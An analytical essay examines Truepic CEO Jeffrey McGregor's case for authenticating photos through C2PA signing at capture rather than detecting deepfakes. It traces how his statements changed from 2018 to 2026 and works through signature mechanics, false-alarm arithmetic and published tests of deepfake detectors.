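# Jeffrey McGregor's case for authenticating real media instead of detecting deepfakes

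## McGregor's argument and how a photo is signed

Jeffrey McGregor is the chief executive of Truepic, a San Diego company whose software verifies photos and videos. He is known for arguing that it is better to authenticate real media than to try to detect deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI to pass for real. Many companies use detection software, which examines a finished file for signs of generation or editing and returns a probability that it is fake. McGregor instead wants the camera to add a cryptographic signature to each photo as it takes it, so that whoever receives the photo can check the signature. This method, called signing at capture, is one way to establish provenance, a record of where a file came from and what people have done to it since.

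McGregor has a degree in information technology from Rutgers University and later ran Dash, a start-up that processed restaurant payments, according to IADAS's *Jeffrey McGregor*, a biography on the site of the International Academy of Digital Arts and Sciences. He told Kaptur, a site about visual technology, that the restaurant-booking company Reserve bought Dash in early 2016 and that he then joined Craig Stack, Truepic's founder. Truepic (2021), a press release, dates the company's founding to 2015, but Qualcomm's *Trust what you see* (2024), an interview with McGregor on the chip maker's blog, dates it to 2016. The product reached the market in 2017, according to Truepic (2018). Its main buyers have been insurers and lenders, who use it to request photos they can rely on instead of sending an inspector.

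McGregor's company, Truepic, sells the remedy he recommends. In September 2021 it raised $26 million from a group led by M12, Microsoft's venture fund, that included Adobe, Sony's innovation fund and Hearst Ventures. James Wu of M12 joined Truepic's board, and his *Welcoming Truepic to the M12 portfolio* (2021) credits McGregor with numerous patents in image forensics and verification. Seven months before that deal, according to C2PA's list of announcements, Truepic had founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) with Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel and Microsoft. C2PA publishes the open standard for signed provenance records that McGregor urges everyone to adopt, and Truepic and two of its investors helped write it. McGregor's argument may still be right, but statements from Truepic or M12 need independent support because both have a financial interest in it.

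### Four claims

The case comes apart into four claims, and any of them could fail while the others stand.

One argument against relying on detection is that detectors fall behind generators. Detectors look for traces that current generators leave in images. Newer generators leave fewer or different traces, so the detectors' makers have to start again. Sherif Hanna, a Truepic vice-president, described this contest to Wharton's Mack Institute as an arms race and argued for establishing which photos are true instead of getting better at spotting fakes. The bluntest wording in Truepic's 2021 funding announcement, that attempts at detection "will fall flat", comes from Wu, not McGregor.

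McGregor himself emphasized scale that month. He told the news site Axios that detection after capture was "not a viable path forward", and Tech Brew (2021) gave his reason as scalability. Even a detector that kept pace with every new generator could be of little use across the whole internet, because somebody would have to run it on every file, including the great majority that are genuine, and then decide what to do with each probability. Signing spreads the work out, since each camera signs only its own photos.

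Detection is also of little use when a photo is real but the claim about it is false, as when a driver sends in last year's photo of a dent. Deceptions like this, made without AI, are called cheapfakes, and they include edited pictures, false dates and reused old images. Ibrahim (2026), in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, calls them a major problem that AI cannot reliably detect. Mounir Ibrahim is Truepic's communications chief, so this is again the company's view, but the argument holds for the reused photo, because examining the image alone cannot show that somebody has attached the wrong date to it.

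The third claim is that when a photo is signed at capture, a recipient can check the signature with certainty. The mathematics supports this if the claim is precise about what the recipient can be certain of.

The last claim is that if viewers know any image might be fake, a guilty party can dismiss a real one. Ibrahim saw this happen as an American diplomat working on Syria. He said in Digital Trends' *How a blockchain-based digital photo notary is fighting fraud and fake news* that members of the UN Security Council undermined photos of atrocities by saying that nobody could prove them authentic. McGregor has also said that the spread of inauthentic content will "discredit real content". Gregory (2026), who is outside the company, supports the claim in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*. He recalls that many claims that real footage from places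 like Syria was false led his human-rights organisation, WITNESS, to start building its own trustworthy-capture tools some fifteen years ago. Gregory has long campaigned for such features in cameras, so he is not neutral on the remedy, but he is a good source on the problem. Neither Ibrahim's account nor Gregory's establishes that a signature would have changed anybody's mind. Ibrahim described the doubts about authenticity as a way to "shrug off responsibility", and a government that wants to do so may well find another excuse if the photos are signed.

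The slogan also opposes signing to detecting more sharply than the product does. Wu writes that Truepic applies its own detection algorithms to the photos it handles. C2PA (2025), a white paper from C2PA's technical group, describes provenance as a complement to deepfake detection, and Ibrahim concedes that authentication is "not a silver bullet".

### One photo of a dented car

Suppose a driver has dented a car door and the insurer asks for a photo through an app that follows the C2PA standard and signs each photo as it is taken. The steps below are a simplified version of the camera photo example in C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*.

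1. The sensor measures light as numbers, and the phone turns them into an image file of, say, twelve million pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue. The app takes this image directly from the camera and accepts nothing from the phone's photo library. It also collects the time, the location and the model of the phone. Truepic's name for its version of this is "controlled capture".
2. The app computes a hash of the image. A hash function turns any quantity of data into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the case of the widely used SHA-256. The same data always give the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one.
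3. The app writes down a set of statements, which the standard calls assertions: the device, the time, what the app did ("created"), and the hash of the image. It then lists these assertions, with a hash of each, in a single structure called the claim.
4. The app signs the claim with a private key. Keys come in pairs. The private key produces signatures and stays secret; the matching public key tests them, and anyone may have it. On phones with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 chip, Truepic's software can do the signing inside a walled-off part of the processor, which makes it harder for an attacker to tamper with the key.
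5. The app attaches a certificate. This is a small file in which a certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities, confirms under its own signature that the public key belongs to a named signer. The signer will usually be the company behind the camera or app, not the driver. If the phone is online, a separate authority can add a time-stamp, which is evidence that the photo and its record existed at that moment. The app then embeds the whole record in the image file. The public name for such a record is a Content Credential.
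6. The insurer's software checks the file. It hashes the image again and compares the result with the hash in the record. It tests the signature with the public key. Finally it traces the certificate to an authority on C2PA's list of trusted ones and looks for any sign that the authority has revoked it.

If *m* is the image and H is the hash function, the assertions *a* contain H(*m*), the claim *c* contains H(*a*), and the signature is *s* = Sign(private key, *c*). The insurer receives an image *m′* and accepts it only if H(*m′*) equals the H(*m*) in the record, H(*a*) equals the hash in *c*, and Verify(public key, *c*, *s*) is true.

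If someone changes one pixel on the car door, raising its red value from 142 to 143, no human eye would notice. But on average about half of the hash's 256 bits flip, so the insurer's first comparison fails. A forger can get past that comparison by writing the new hash into the record, but then the assertions no longer match the claim. If the forger rewrites the claim to fit, the signature fails, because making a new one takes the private key. The forger could sign with their own key, and the signature would verify, but no authority on the list would have issued the certificate. The chance that an altered photo matches the old hash by luck is one in 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits.

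The check doesn't distinguish important changes from trivial ones. Deleting the dent breaks the seal, but so does saving the photo at a lower resolution, which C2PA says social media platforms do routinely. An honest editor can use software that adds a new signed record referring back to the old one, but a dishonest editor can remove the record, leaving an unsigned photo like most photos ever taken. The insurer can refuse such a photo and ask for another, but someone scrolling through the news can't do that, and can't treat every unsigned picture as a fake.

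### The comparison with websites

In an April 2023 interview for Tech Policy Press, *Project Demonstrates Potential of New Transparency Standard for Synthetic Media* (Hendrix, 2023), McGregor said the system was very similar to the one behind SSL certificates. These certificates let a web browser confirm that it has reached a bank's real site, for example. The comparison is accurate because Content Credentials use the same certificate format as secure websites, X.509, though C2PA keeps its own list of trusted authorities instead of using the browsers' list.

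McGregor said one difference is that a website uses the same certificate for every visitor, whereas Truepic issues a new one for each photo or video. He did not tell Hendrix why. One effect is that an authority can revoke the certificate behind a single doubtful photo without invalidating the customer's other photos.

The analogy also applies to Truepic's business. When Hendrix asked what customers were buying, McGregor said it was software backed by infrastructure, including a certificate authority that Truepic manages. Each certificate cost "fractions and fractions of a penny". He thought every piece of content generated on the internet should carry a signature, which would benefit a company that charges per certificate.

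### The earlier design

Before Truepic used certificates of this kind, it had a system built around the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers copy so that nobody can secretly rewrite an old entry. McGregor describes this system in two undated interviews. The Digital Trends interview appeared no later than 13 February 2018, when Schonauer (2018) quoted it in *State of the Art*. The Kaptur interview must have taken place after the sale of Dash in early 2016, and it probably comes from around the same time as the Digital Trends interview, since McGregor sets out much the same design in both.

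In that design the phone was only a "lens", as McGregor put it, and the real camera was software on Truepic's server. The app hashed the photo before sending it. The server then stamped it with its own time, so changing the phone's clock didn't affect the timestamp, and checked the GPS position against nearby Wi-Fi signals and air pressure. It also ran a series of image tests and wrote a hash to the blockchain, all within about 12 seconds of the shutter press. The recipient confirmed the photo by opening a web page with its serial number.

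McGregor told Kaptur that blockchain was "the technological breakthrough that makes Truepic possible", because it had become virtually impossible to rely on a single organisation to look after data. But the ledger entry could prove only that a certain hash existed by a certain time. Truepic's server had filled in the time and place before the ledger was involved, so their accuracy depended on the server. McGregor said the copy would "forever stay true", but a false record would have been just as permanent. When he described the technology to Hendrix five years later, he did not mention blockchain. The signed record now travels inside the file, and anyone with C2PA software can check it without visiting Truepic's website. This system again relies on trusting organisations, in this case the certificate authorities, and Truepic runs one of them.

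The change of design did not prevent one old trick. "What we saw early on were people taking photos of other photos," McGregor told Digital Trends, giving the example of a picture of a damaged Honda Civic found through an image search. The phone correctly records when and where it took the photo, but the photo shows somebody else's accident. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that in September 2026 developers raised the same objection to a signing camera from Apple. Truepic responded to the problem with tests for whether the camera was facing a flat surface or a real scene. McGregor said these worked "with a high degree of accuracy" but gave no figure. The tests are a form of detection and have an error rate, so they do not provide the same certainty as the signature.

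### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular private key signed these exact bytes and that nobody has altered them since. With a trusted time-stamp, it also proves that the bytes existed by a given time. According to C2PA's white paper, Content Credentials show only whether the provenance data are well formed, free from tampering and signed by someone on a known list, not whether they are "true".

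A valid signature does not prove that a camera was used. The occasion for Hendrix's interview was a video that Truepic had signed together with the studio Revel.ai, in which an AI-generated likeness of the author Nina Schick delivers a message. The signature was valid, and the video was labeled in the attached record as containing AI-generated content. In the case of the dented car, the driver can deceive the insurer without tampering with a file. The driver can hit the door with a hammer, take a photo through the approved app that passes every signature check, and use it to claim for a collision that never happened.

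## What McGregor has said since 2018, and what changed

Signatures can't help authenticate unsigned photos, and in 2018 nearly every photo was unsigned. Truepic bought a detector that December.

### The Fourandsix purchase

The seller was Fourandsix Technologies of San Jose. Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist then at Dartmouth College, had founded it with Kevin Conner, a former Adobe vice-president. Every model of phone or camera compresses pictures in its own way, according to Axios' *Truepic acquires rival startup to combat deepfakes*, and Fourandsix's software, Izitru, used those differences to tell whether somebody had altered an existing photo in a program such as Photoshop. Izitru worked only on still images. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had licensed it earlier that year.

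Truepic had 25 employees at the time. McGregor acknowledged to Axios that getting its technology into phones' built-in cameras and onto social media would probably take ten years. The company said it needed options in the meantime for photos taken without the technology.

He presented the purchase as more than a stopgap. In Truepic's press release, he called Fourandsix's expertise and technology "the perfect complement" to his company's camera. In a Medium post that de Crescenzo quotes in *Truepic Acquires Image Forensics IP to Broaden Anti-Fraud Offering*, he wrote that Truepic would develop a new product to find manipulation in photos from outside sources, and he called both methods "important tools" for getting people to believe online pictures again.

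Farid joined Truepic's board of advisors as part of the deal. In written testimony to the US House science committee, Farid (2019) recommended developing both controlled capture and forensics, and disclosed in a footnote that Truepic paid him. *‘We no longer know what reality is.’*, Korn's CNN report of June 2023, quoted both Farid and McGregor but described Farid only as a digital forensics expert and Berkeley professor. Truepic's *About us* page still lists him as an adviser in 2026. His support for using both methods is expert but not disinterested, because he has sold the company a detector and taken its pay.

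### A phone that signs in hardware

In October 2020 Truepic showed Android Police, a news site about Android phones, a prototype that signed photos inside Qualcomm's Snapdragon 865 chip. The user chose a "Secure" mode in the phone's built-in camera app. From the moment the user pressed the shutter until the phone saved the file, the picture stayed in a protected part of the chip where neither the user nor other software could interfere with it. Screen-sharing could not show even the camera's preview, so Truepic had to point a second camera at the phone.

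The phone sealed the pixels, time, location and a 3D depth map into an ordinary JPEG file. The depth map defended against rebroadcast attacks, the old trick of photographing another photo, because it could show whether the camera had been pointed at a flat screen or a real object such as a crumpled bumper.

This changed the mechanism substantially, because the phone now did the work that Truepic's server had done in the blockchain design. But the sealed data did not survive editing or conversion to another file format, and the system could not yet handle video. Android Police's reporter thought the system would be of limited use until Adobe, Google, Apple, Facebook and others agreed to pass the data along.

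McGregor called the prototype "a scalable, long-term solution to the problem of visual deception online". Truepic used "scalable" to mean that manufacturers could put it into hundreds of millions of phones and that nobody would have to install a separate app. The company aimed to achieve "a shared sense of visual reality across the internet" by 2030. Truepic repeated that goal almost word for word in its funding announcement eleven months later, but left out the year.

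### "Not a viable path forward"

McGregor made his harshest criticism of detection in September 2021, the week of that announcement, when he told Axios that detection after capture could not scale and was "not a viable path forward". Taken literally, this criticism applies to Izitru, which existed to detect manipulated media after capture. The two statements can't be reconciled by supposing that he had insurers in mind in 2018 and the whole internet in 2021, because his Medium post was also about the whole internet.

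Truepic's description of itself had changed in the same way. At the end of the 2018 press release, the company said it used image forensics to evaluate "traditional" photos and videos. In the matching paragraph from September 2021, it mentioned only secure cameras and provenance. It was also announcing new funding to expand its camera technology, which gave McGregor a reason to draw the contrast between authentication and detection as sharply as he could.

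Yet the product still included detection, and Wu mentioned its detection algorithms that same week. In the early interview published as Kaptur's *10 questions for a founder*, McGregor had said that his company used AI to look for fraud in the photos passing through its system, and that there were so many photos that algorithms had to make all of these decisions.

Detection scaled well enough when Truepic did it, but the conditions were easier. Truepic's own app had taken the photo, its server could compare the photo with readings from the phone's sensors, and a customer who doubted the result could ask for another picture. A detector on a social network may have only the file, so McGregor's objection is much stronger there than in an insurer's claims system.

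In 2018 McGregor told the public that detection would be an important tool for the internet, but in 2021 he said it was not viable. He had changed his mind, or at least what he told the public. If he meant in 2021 only that detection should not be the internet's main defense, the Fourandsix purchase qualifies his statement without contradicting it. That reading fits what the company did before and afterwards.

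Tech Brew's *Anti-deepfake company Truepic authenticates images, rather than detecting fakes* reported McGregor giving only one reason for this approach, which was scale. In this period, it was his colleague Sherif Hanna who argued that detectors fall behind. Hanna also made this argument to the design organisation behind The Index Project's *Restoring truth and trust online*, describing the problem as a "vicious circle".

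### Fake popes and a signed deepfake

Image generators gave McGregor a much larger audience in 2023. On 22 March, the podcast The Next Great Thing released *Jeff McGregor, CEO, Truepic*, a 31-minute conversation with him. The episode description opens with a forecast that AI will generate over 90% of everything on the internet before the end of the decade. That is the show's wording, and it shouldn't be attributed to McGregor unless a recording confirms he said it. Within days of the episode's release, pictures of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket had fooled many people.

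Truepic and the studio Revel.ai released their signed deepfake of Nina Schick in early April. Until then McGregor had mostly talked about proving that real photos were real, but now he was applying the same signature to synthetic video so that its makers could disclose that it was synthetic. Viewers who moved the cursor over a small icon in the corner saw that the video contained AI-generated content, that Revel.ai had made it, and when. McGregor told Hendrix that the icon would disappear if anybody changed the video.

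He also said that consumers could now "stop guessing" whether something was a deepfake, which was too strong. Revel.ai wanted the label, and McGregor pointed out that studios like it gain credit for their work that way. Someone making a fake to deceive people does not want the label and will not sign the work. The labels are therefore useful for sorting the growing amount of harmless AI content, but viewers still have to guess about unlabeled media.

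The step also weakened the original idea, because a Truepic seal no longer meant that a camera had taken the picture, and a viewer had to open the record to find out.

McGregor told Hendrix that the tools and the open standard existed and that AI companies were willing to mark their output, but that the platforms did not accept or display the marks. No video player that Hendrix asked about supported the standard yet, so Truepic supplied a snippet of code that included a compatible player with the video. McGregor said that people who wanted to be transparent were "being blocked" by companies that were slow or unwilling, and that it would probably take pressure from legislators to move some of them. Ibrahim separately said that the platforms' incentives were "just not aligned right now".

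Platform involvement in C2PA declined after 2021, when Truepic's announcement named Twitter as a member of the steering committee. By April 2023, McGregor was saying that platforms were not involved. Their involvement later increased, and Qualcomm's November 2024 interview lists Google, Meta and Amazon on the committee.

He was more modest about what signing could do for individuals. Ibrahim worried most about local fakes, such as a recording of a school principal making racist remarks, which nobody would debunk as fast as a fake picture of Donald Trump in handcuffs. McGregor shared that concern, also raised non-consensual deepfake pornography, and said that media literacy had to improve very quickly. Signing does little against such pornography, because the images can humiliate their victim even when every viewer knows they are fake.

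In May 2023 a picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently AI-generated, caused a brief sell-off on the stock market. McGregor told Korn that it was "truly the tip of the iceberg", and added the line that best sums up his case from that year: "When anything can be faked, everything can be fake." He meant that fakes cast doubt on genuine pictures. Signing would have done little against the Pentagon picture itself, because hardly any news photos carried signatures in 2023 and the lack of one would not have made a trader suspicious. The authorities debunked the picture by ordinary means.

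The phrase "arms race" in Korn's report comes from Kevin Guo, chief executive of the detection company Hive Moderation, though it sounds like McGregor. Guo said his staff had to keep finding new ways people made fakes and adding them to the company's data. This is better evidence coming from Guo because he sells detection and has no reason to disparage it.

### Both methods, for now

In March 2024 Truepic softened its position on detection, writing in an unsigned blog post, *How Can We Tell What is Real Online?* (2024), that "we need both" provenance and detection. McGregor was running the company at the time, but the post does not prove that his own view had changed.

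The post's reasoning nearly reverses McGregor's 2021 argument that detection did not scale. Truepic now lists as one of detection's main benefits that it does not depend on wide adoption, since a company can buy a detector today and run it only on files that somebody has questioned. Provenance is harder to scale because camera makers, software companies and others have to build it in at every important point before the public gets much out of it. Truepic calls this provenance's "most significant drawback".

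The company kept the rest of its case. It still expected detectors to struggle as generators improved, and argued that even a small error rate would produce a very large number of errors across the internet. Its example of a cheapfake that no detector could catch was an ordinary photo taken with the phone's clock set to the wrong date.

Truepic called detection an "interim solution" for the years in which most media lack provenance. An interim solution is not a path forward, so the post is just about consistent with the 2021 statement. But in the post Truepic also saw a use for detection when someone removes the Content Credential from an AI image, deliberately or by accident. People will be able to do that however many cameras and generators adopt the standard, so on Truepic's own account the need for detection has no obvious end.

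McGregor appeared on an online panel the next month. In Digital Imaging Reporter's write-up, *Reestablishing Trust in Visuals*, the organiser, Hans Hartman, concludes that provenance, watermarks (hidden signals in the pixels) and detection should reinforce one another. He had invited one company selling each method, including Truepic, so a different conclusion would have been a little awkward for him.

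In the Qualcomm interview that November, McGregor said, "AI is not the problem." He thought it had only made a solution more urgent. This is one of his most consistent positions. The frauds he described in 2018 required only a search engine and a second phone, so even a perfect detector of AI images would not have caught them. Truepic said in a 2020 release that its camera would counter cheapfakes as well as deepfakes.

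### Visual risk

By late 2025 McGregor was using a new term, "visual risk." In *Why you need to understand Visual Risk today*, an undated essay that mentions OpenAI's Sora 2 video generator, he defined it as the weaknesses in digital images that make fraud possible. He found these weaknesses in the pixels, the metadata (the time, location and other details stored with the picture), and the device that made the picture.

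McGregor's view of detecting fakes from their pixels had not changed much. He wrote that no detector can separate real from synthetic "in real time, at scale, and with unquestionable accuracy". A detector could fail that demanding test and still be well worth having. He was almost as critical of the tools on his own side. He conceded that C2PA records and watermarks such as Google's SynthID can help to mark AI content, but said they are "often stripped or lost" as images travel. He proposed giving up on a foolproof check for pictures found online and controlling how the picture is made, by requiring the policyholder to take a new photo in a special app.

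Even there he relied on detection to catch rebroadcast attacks. He recommended checking whether the object in front of the camera was flat and looking for moiré patterns, the ripples that can appear when a camera photographs a screen. He said this could "help mitigate" the problem, a weaker claim than in 2018, when he credited similar tests with a high degree of accuracy.

His example for metadata shows why a signature isn't enough. A fraudster in a department store uses one app to fake the phone's location and the insurer's app to photograph a piece of jewelry. The picture is new and its pixels are unaltered, but the metadata places the jewelry in the fraudster's home. The insurer issues a policy, and some months later the fraudster reports the jewelry lost. If the phone signed whatever location it had, the signature would be valid even though the location was false.

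McGregor therefore wanted the phone checked before the app signs the record. This check, called device attestation, should prove that nobody has modified the phone's system software or is feeding it false data. If the device is not secure, he wrote, "no amount of verification" can fully guarantee the result. This more careful statement is in tension with his claim a few paragraphs earlier that secure capture is the only way to "guarantee" authentic pixels.

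The location cross-checking was not new, as Truepic had been doing it since its blockchain days. But McGregor used to lead with the permanence of the record, and in the essay the cryptographic seal comes near the end, after a good deal of work to make sure the information is reliable enough to seal.

The Risk Network, which Truepic (2025) announced in September, goes further in this direction. It lets banks, lenders and other firms that opt in share warnings about suspicious devices, falsified locations and attempted image fraud. If a similar pattern turns up at another member, that firm gets an alert in real time. McGregor said the aim was to give companies "strong, actionable signals". Such a signal is a reason for suspicion, not proof, so it is more like a detector's output than a signature. The announcement gives no figures for frauds caught or for honest customers flagged by mistake.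 Mistaken flags matter more when firms share warnings, because one firm's mistake can reach others.

Truepic says it anonymizes the shared data, but a network that warns members about suspicious devices presumably has to recognize a device when it comes back. In 2020, Truepic had advertised its prototype camera as having no need "to uniquely identify the user or the device". The camera was a separate product meant for everybody, while the network is meant for fraud departments.

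### From the internet to the claims department

Truepic served businesses from early on, alongside its public-interest work. Insurers were already its first commercial market when it bought Fourandsix, and the users McGregor listed for Kaptur included property managers and employers who had staff clock in with a selfie. After a 17-year-old got Twitter to verify a congressional candidate he had invented, Truepic helped the election site Ballotpedia verify more than 1,000 real candidates.

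The problem McGregor talks about has changed. His biography on the page for Visual 1st's April 2024 panel, *Re-establishing Trust in Visuals*, describes Truepic as building "authenticity infrastructure for the internet" and helping viewers tell human-generated from computer-generated media. By September 2025, the company was a provider of "Visual Risk Intelligence" that helped enterprises prevent fraud.

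His 2026 statements are similar. In January, in a release about Kerry Cooper, who chairs the boards of Mozilla and the utility PG&E, Truepic quoted him on the "unprecedented pressure" that AI-driven fraud was putting on retailers and manufacturers. The 2026 announcements in Truepic's *Newsroom* concern home-improvement loans, construction lending, insurance claims and warranties. One describes a partnership with the phone-case maker OtterBox. Truepic counts more than 100,000 warranty claims with authenticated images in the partnership's first four months. In another, Truepic (2026) offered Canadian insurers authenticated photos as a defense against AI-powered fraud. Ibrahim now makes the wider public argument more than McGregor does, and in October 2026 was writing about drone strikes as well as car insurance.

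McGregor has not said why his emphasis shifted, but the obstacle he described to Hendrix may explain it. On the open internet, his method depends on phone makers, software companies and platforms that he does not control, whereas an insurer can tell a customer which app to use.

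## Does detection lose? Arithmetic and tests of detectors

Unlike insurers, newsrooms and social networks can't choose the camera app people use. They receive unsigned files, so it matters to them whether detectors are bound to fall behind generators, as Truepic's staff argue, and whether detection fails at scale, as McGregor told Axios in 2021.

### Training a generator against a detector

Some generators are trained to fool a detector. The best-known design is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. *SoK* (Le, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a survey and test of deepfake detectors, credits GANs with advancing realistic image synthesis, especially of human faces. The generator turns random numbers into an image. A second network, the discriminator, receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates the probability that each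 is real. The training program corrects the discriminator's mistakes, adjusts the generator so that its next images score higher, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times.

Suppose half of the mixture is real. If *p*(x) is the probability of an image x among real images and *q*(x) its probability among generated ones, the best possible discriminator gives it the score

D(x) = *p*(x) / (*p*(x) + *q*(x)).

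A perfect generator would make *q* equal to *p*, so the discriminator would score every image, real or generated, at 1/2 and do no better than chance.

A forger who can get a detector to score their files can adjust a fake until it passes. Farid, who had a financial stake in Truepic, described this practice in the Wall Street Journal in July 2019, saying that some forgers already paired a system that altered images with another that tried to tell the results from authentic ones (Summerville, 2019, *‘Deepfakes’ Trigger a Race to Fight Manipulated Photos and Videos*).

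A generator that fools one detector may not fool another. With equal numbers of real and fake images, the best accuracy any detector can reach is 1/2 + *d*/2, where *d* measures how far apart the distributions of real and fake images, *p* and *q*, are, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. Training a generator against a discriminator removes the differences that discriminator can detect, but may leave others that a different detector could use.

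GANs, for example, are trained against a discriminator, but a different detector could still spot their images. Researchers often score detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real file. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists one open-source detector with an AUC of 0.98 on its original test images, which included a collection made by GANs.

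Defenders have practical advantages too. A company can keep its detector private so that forgers can't practice against it. It can also retrain the detector when a new generator comes out, while fakes already online stay the same. Retraining helps a court more than it helps a stock trader who has to react to a picture within minutes.

Live video may also favor the defender. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, Farid predicted that detectors would master live streams before files. He reasoned that someone making a file can work on it all day, but an impostor on a video call has to produce the fake in real time, while the detector can wait five seconds and examine hundreds of frames. Farid co-founded GetReal Security, which sells a product for checking video calls, so he has a commercial interest in this prediction.

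Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who works on detection, was less hopeful in Columbia Journalism Review's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025). He said detectors go out of date when their training data lack the newest kinds of fake, and that people who set out to deceive become very good at hiding their traces. He still thought detection was worth the investment, because it means that making a convincing fake takes more than a few clicks.

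### What a 1% error rate costs

In its 2024 post, Truepic cited an estimate that AI had generated 15 billion images in 2023 and concluded that a detector that was right 99% of the time would miss 150 million of them.

The multiplication is right, but the same detector would catch the other 14.85 billion images. The 150 million it missed would not all be successful deceptions, because many AI images are not meant to deceive anyone. The larger omission is false alarms, since Truepic's calculation leaves out real pictures even though it warned in the same passage that calling a real picture AI-generated could be quite harmful.

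Including them makes the case against detection stronger. If a fraction *b* of the files are fake, and a detector flags a fraction *t* of the fakes and a fraction *f* of the real files, then the share of its alarms that are correct is

*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The table assumes a detector that is right 99% of the time on both real and fake files, so *t* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.01. The volumes and the proportions of fakes are made up for illustration.

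| | Fakes flagged | Fakes missed | Real images flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion online images, 1% fake | 9.9 million | 100,000 | 9.9 million | 50% |
| 10,000 insurance photos, 5% fake | 495 | 5 | 95 | 84% |

Half of this excellent detector's alarms on the internet are wrong, because real images there outnumber fakes by 99 to 1. Farid compared frequent false alarms to car alarms, which everybody ignores. The insurer does much better with the same software. If a claims handler spends five minutes on each of its 590 flagged photos, the review takes about 49 hours. At the same pace, reviewing the internet's 19.8 million alarms would take 1.65 million hours.

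A platform could run a second detector on everything the first one flagged. If the second were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, only 99,000 false alarms would remain, and 99% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But full independence is unlikely, because detectors trained on similar data tend to misjudge the same images, such as blurry photos.

The platform could also check only the posts that are spreading, which are a far smaller set than all posts and which it can already identify. In October 2026, CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported Farid's estimate that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. If *b* were one half, 99% of the alarms from a single detector would be correct. Farid's figure is one expert's estimate, and "fake" may cover more than deepfakes. Still, McGregor's scale argument works against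 scanning everything and does not rule out checking a smaller set of files that are more likely to be fake.

All of this assumes 99% accuracy, which no detector came close to on real-world material in the tests below.

### Sixteen detectors on fakes from the internet

Le and colleagues, who work at Australia's science agency CSIRO and South Korea's Sungkyunkwan University, tested 16 open-source detectors, choosing only ones designed to work on unfamiliar fakes. For one test, they made 196 fakes by running videos of paid actors through seven face-swapping and animation methods, and they also included 54 real videos. The two best detectors had average scores above 98%.

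The detectors' average AUC was lower on two public collections, at 0.79 on celebrity videos from YouTube and 0.69 on a Facebook collection with poorer lighting and more background noise. The researchers then tested the detectors on 1,383 fake and 513 real clips that other people had posted on Reddit, YouTube, Bilibili and TikTok. No detector had an AUC above 0.70 on these clips.

Some detectors looked better on F1, a measure that combines the share of fakes caught with the share of alarms that are correct. They scored above 84%. But 73% of the clips were fake, so a program that called every clip fake would also score 84%, and Le and colleagues found that a few detectors failed to recognize any real footage. Columbia Journalism Review mistook an AUC for a catch rate when it reported that the best models in the study catch AI content about two-thirds of the time.

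CSIRO's *Research reveals major vulnerabilities in deepfake detectors* (2025) reported that none of the 16 detectors tested could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. That is a fair description of those 16, but they date from 2019 to 2023, and most were trained on one collection of older fakes. The researchers also had to leave out commercial detectors because their makers keep the code private.

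### Commercial detectors and retraining

Chandra and colleagues did include commercial detectors. Most of the researchers worked with TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit that let journalists, and later the public, submit suspicious media for checking. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from those submissions and from posts flagged on social media. The material had circulated in 2024 and covered 52 languages. People tended to submit media they couldn't judge, so the collection is harder to classify than typical online media.

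The open-source detectors' AUC was lower than in their original publications by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, which left many of them close to guessing. The best commercial detectors did better, with accuracy of 78% on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings.

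They then retrained the open-source detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. One video detector's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.82, and one audio detector's from 0.58 to 0.92. Image detectors barely improved on average, which the researchers attributed to too few training images. Detectors do fall behind, as Truepic says, but retraining on fresh examples can restore most of the lost performance in some of them. Someone has to keep finding and labeling those examples, and new fakes get past the detectors in the meantime.

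Retraining did not fix every weakness. Background music, which any forger can add, cut the audio detectors' accuracy by 18% and made them miss many more fakes. The video detectors performed poorly when only one face in a group was fake, or when someone had altered an object but not the faces.

The best commercial image detector caught 71% of the fakes in its test, and 99% of its alarms were correct. About 63% of the test images were fake, so those figures imply that it wrongly flagged a little over 1% of the real ones. Among the insurer's 10,000 photos, it would catch 355 fakes, miss 145 and flag roughly 115 real ones. About three in four alarms would still be correct. The 145 misses are the bigger problem, since the imaginary 99% detector missed only five. The detector may do worse on an insurer's photos, which are mostly of cars and roofs, because Chandra and colleagues kept only images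 with realistic human faces.

Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, tested detectors on a much larger set of more than 500,000 images designed to imitate real-world conditions. Fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 0.60.

Generators have improved a great deal since 2024, so these scores don't necessarily apply to the fakes of 2026. *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), a July 6 segment on the public radio program Here & Now, summarizes Farid's view that deepfakes have become so good that they are evading tools he created to spot them. The summary gives no rate, and Farid has newer tools to sell, which gives him some reason to call the old ones beaten. Still, the admission is awkward for the founder of a detection company, and it supports Truepic's claim that detection is falling behind better than anything Truepic has published.

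### "Less than 12 months"

In the same July 2019 article in which Farid described paired systems, McGregor told Summerville that most people could still easily spot synthetic videos but would not be able to for much longer: "I'd predict we see visually undetectable deepfakes in less than 12 months."

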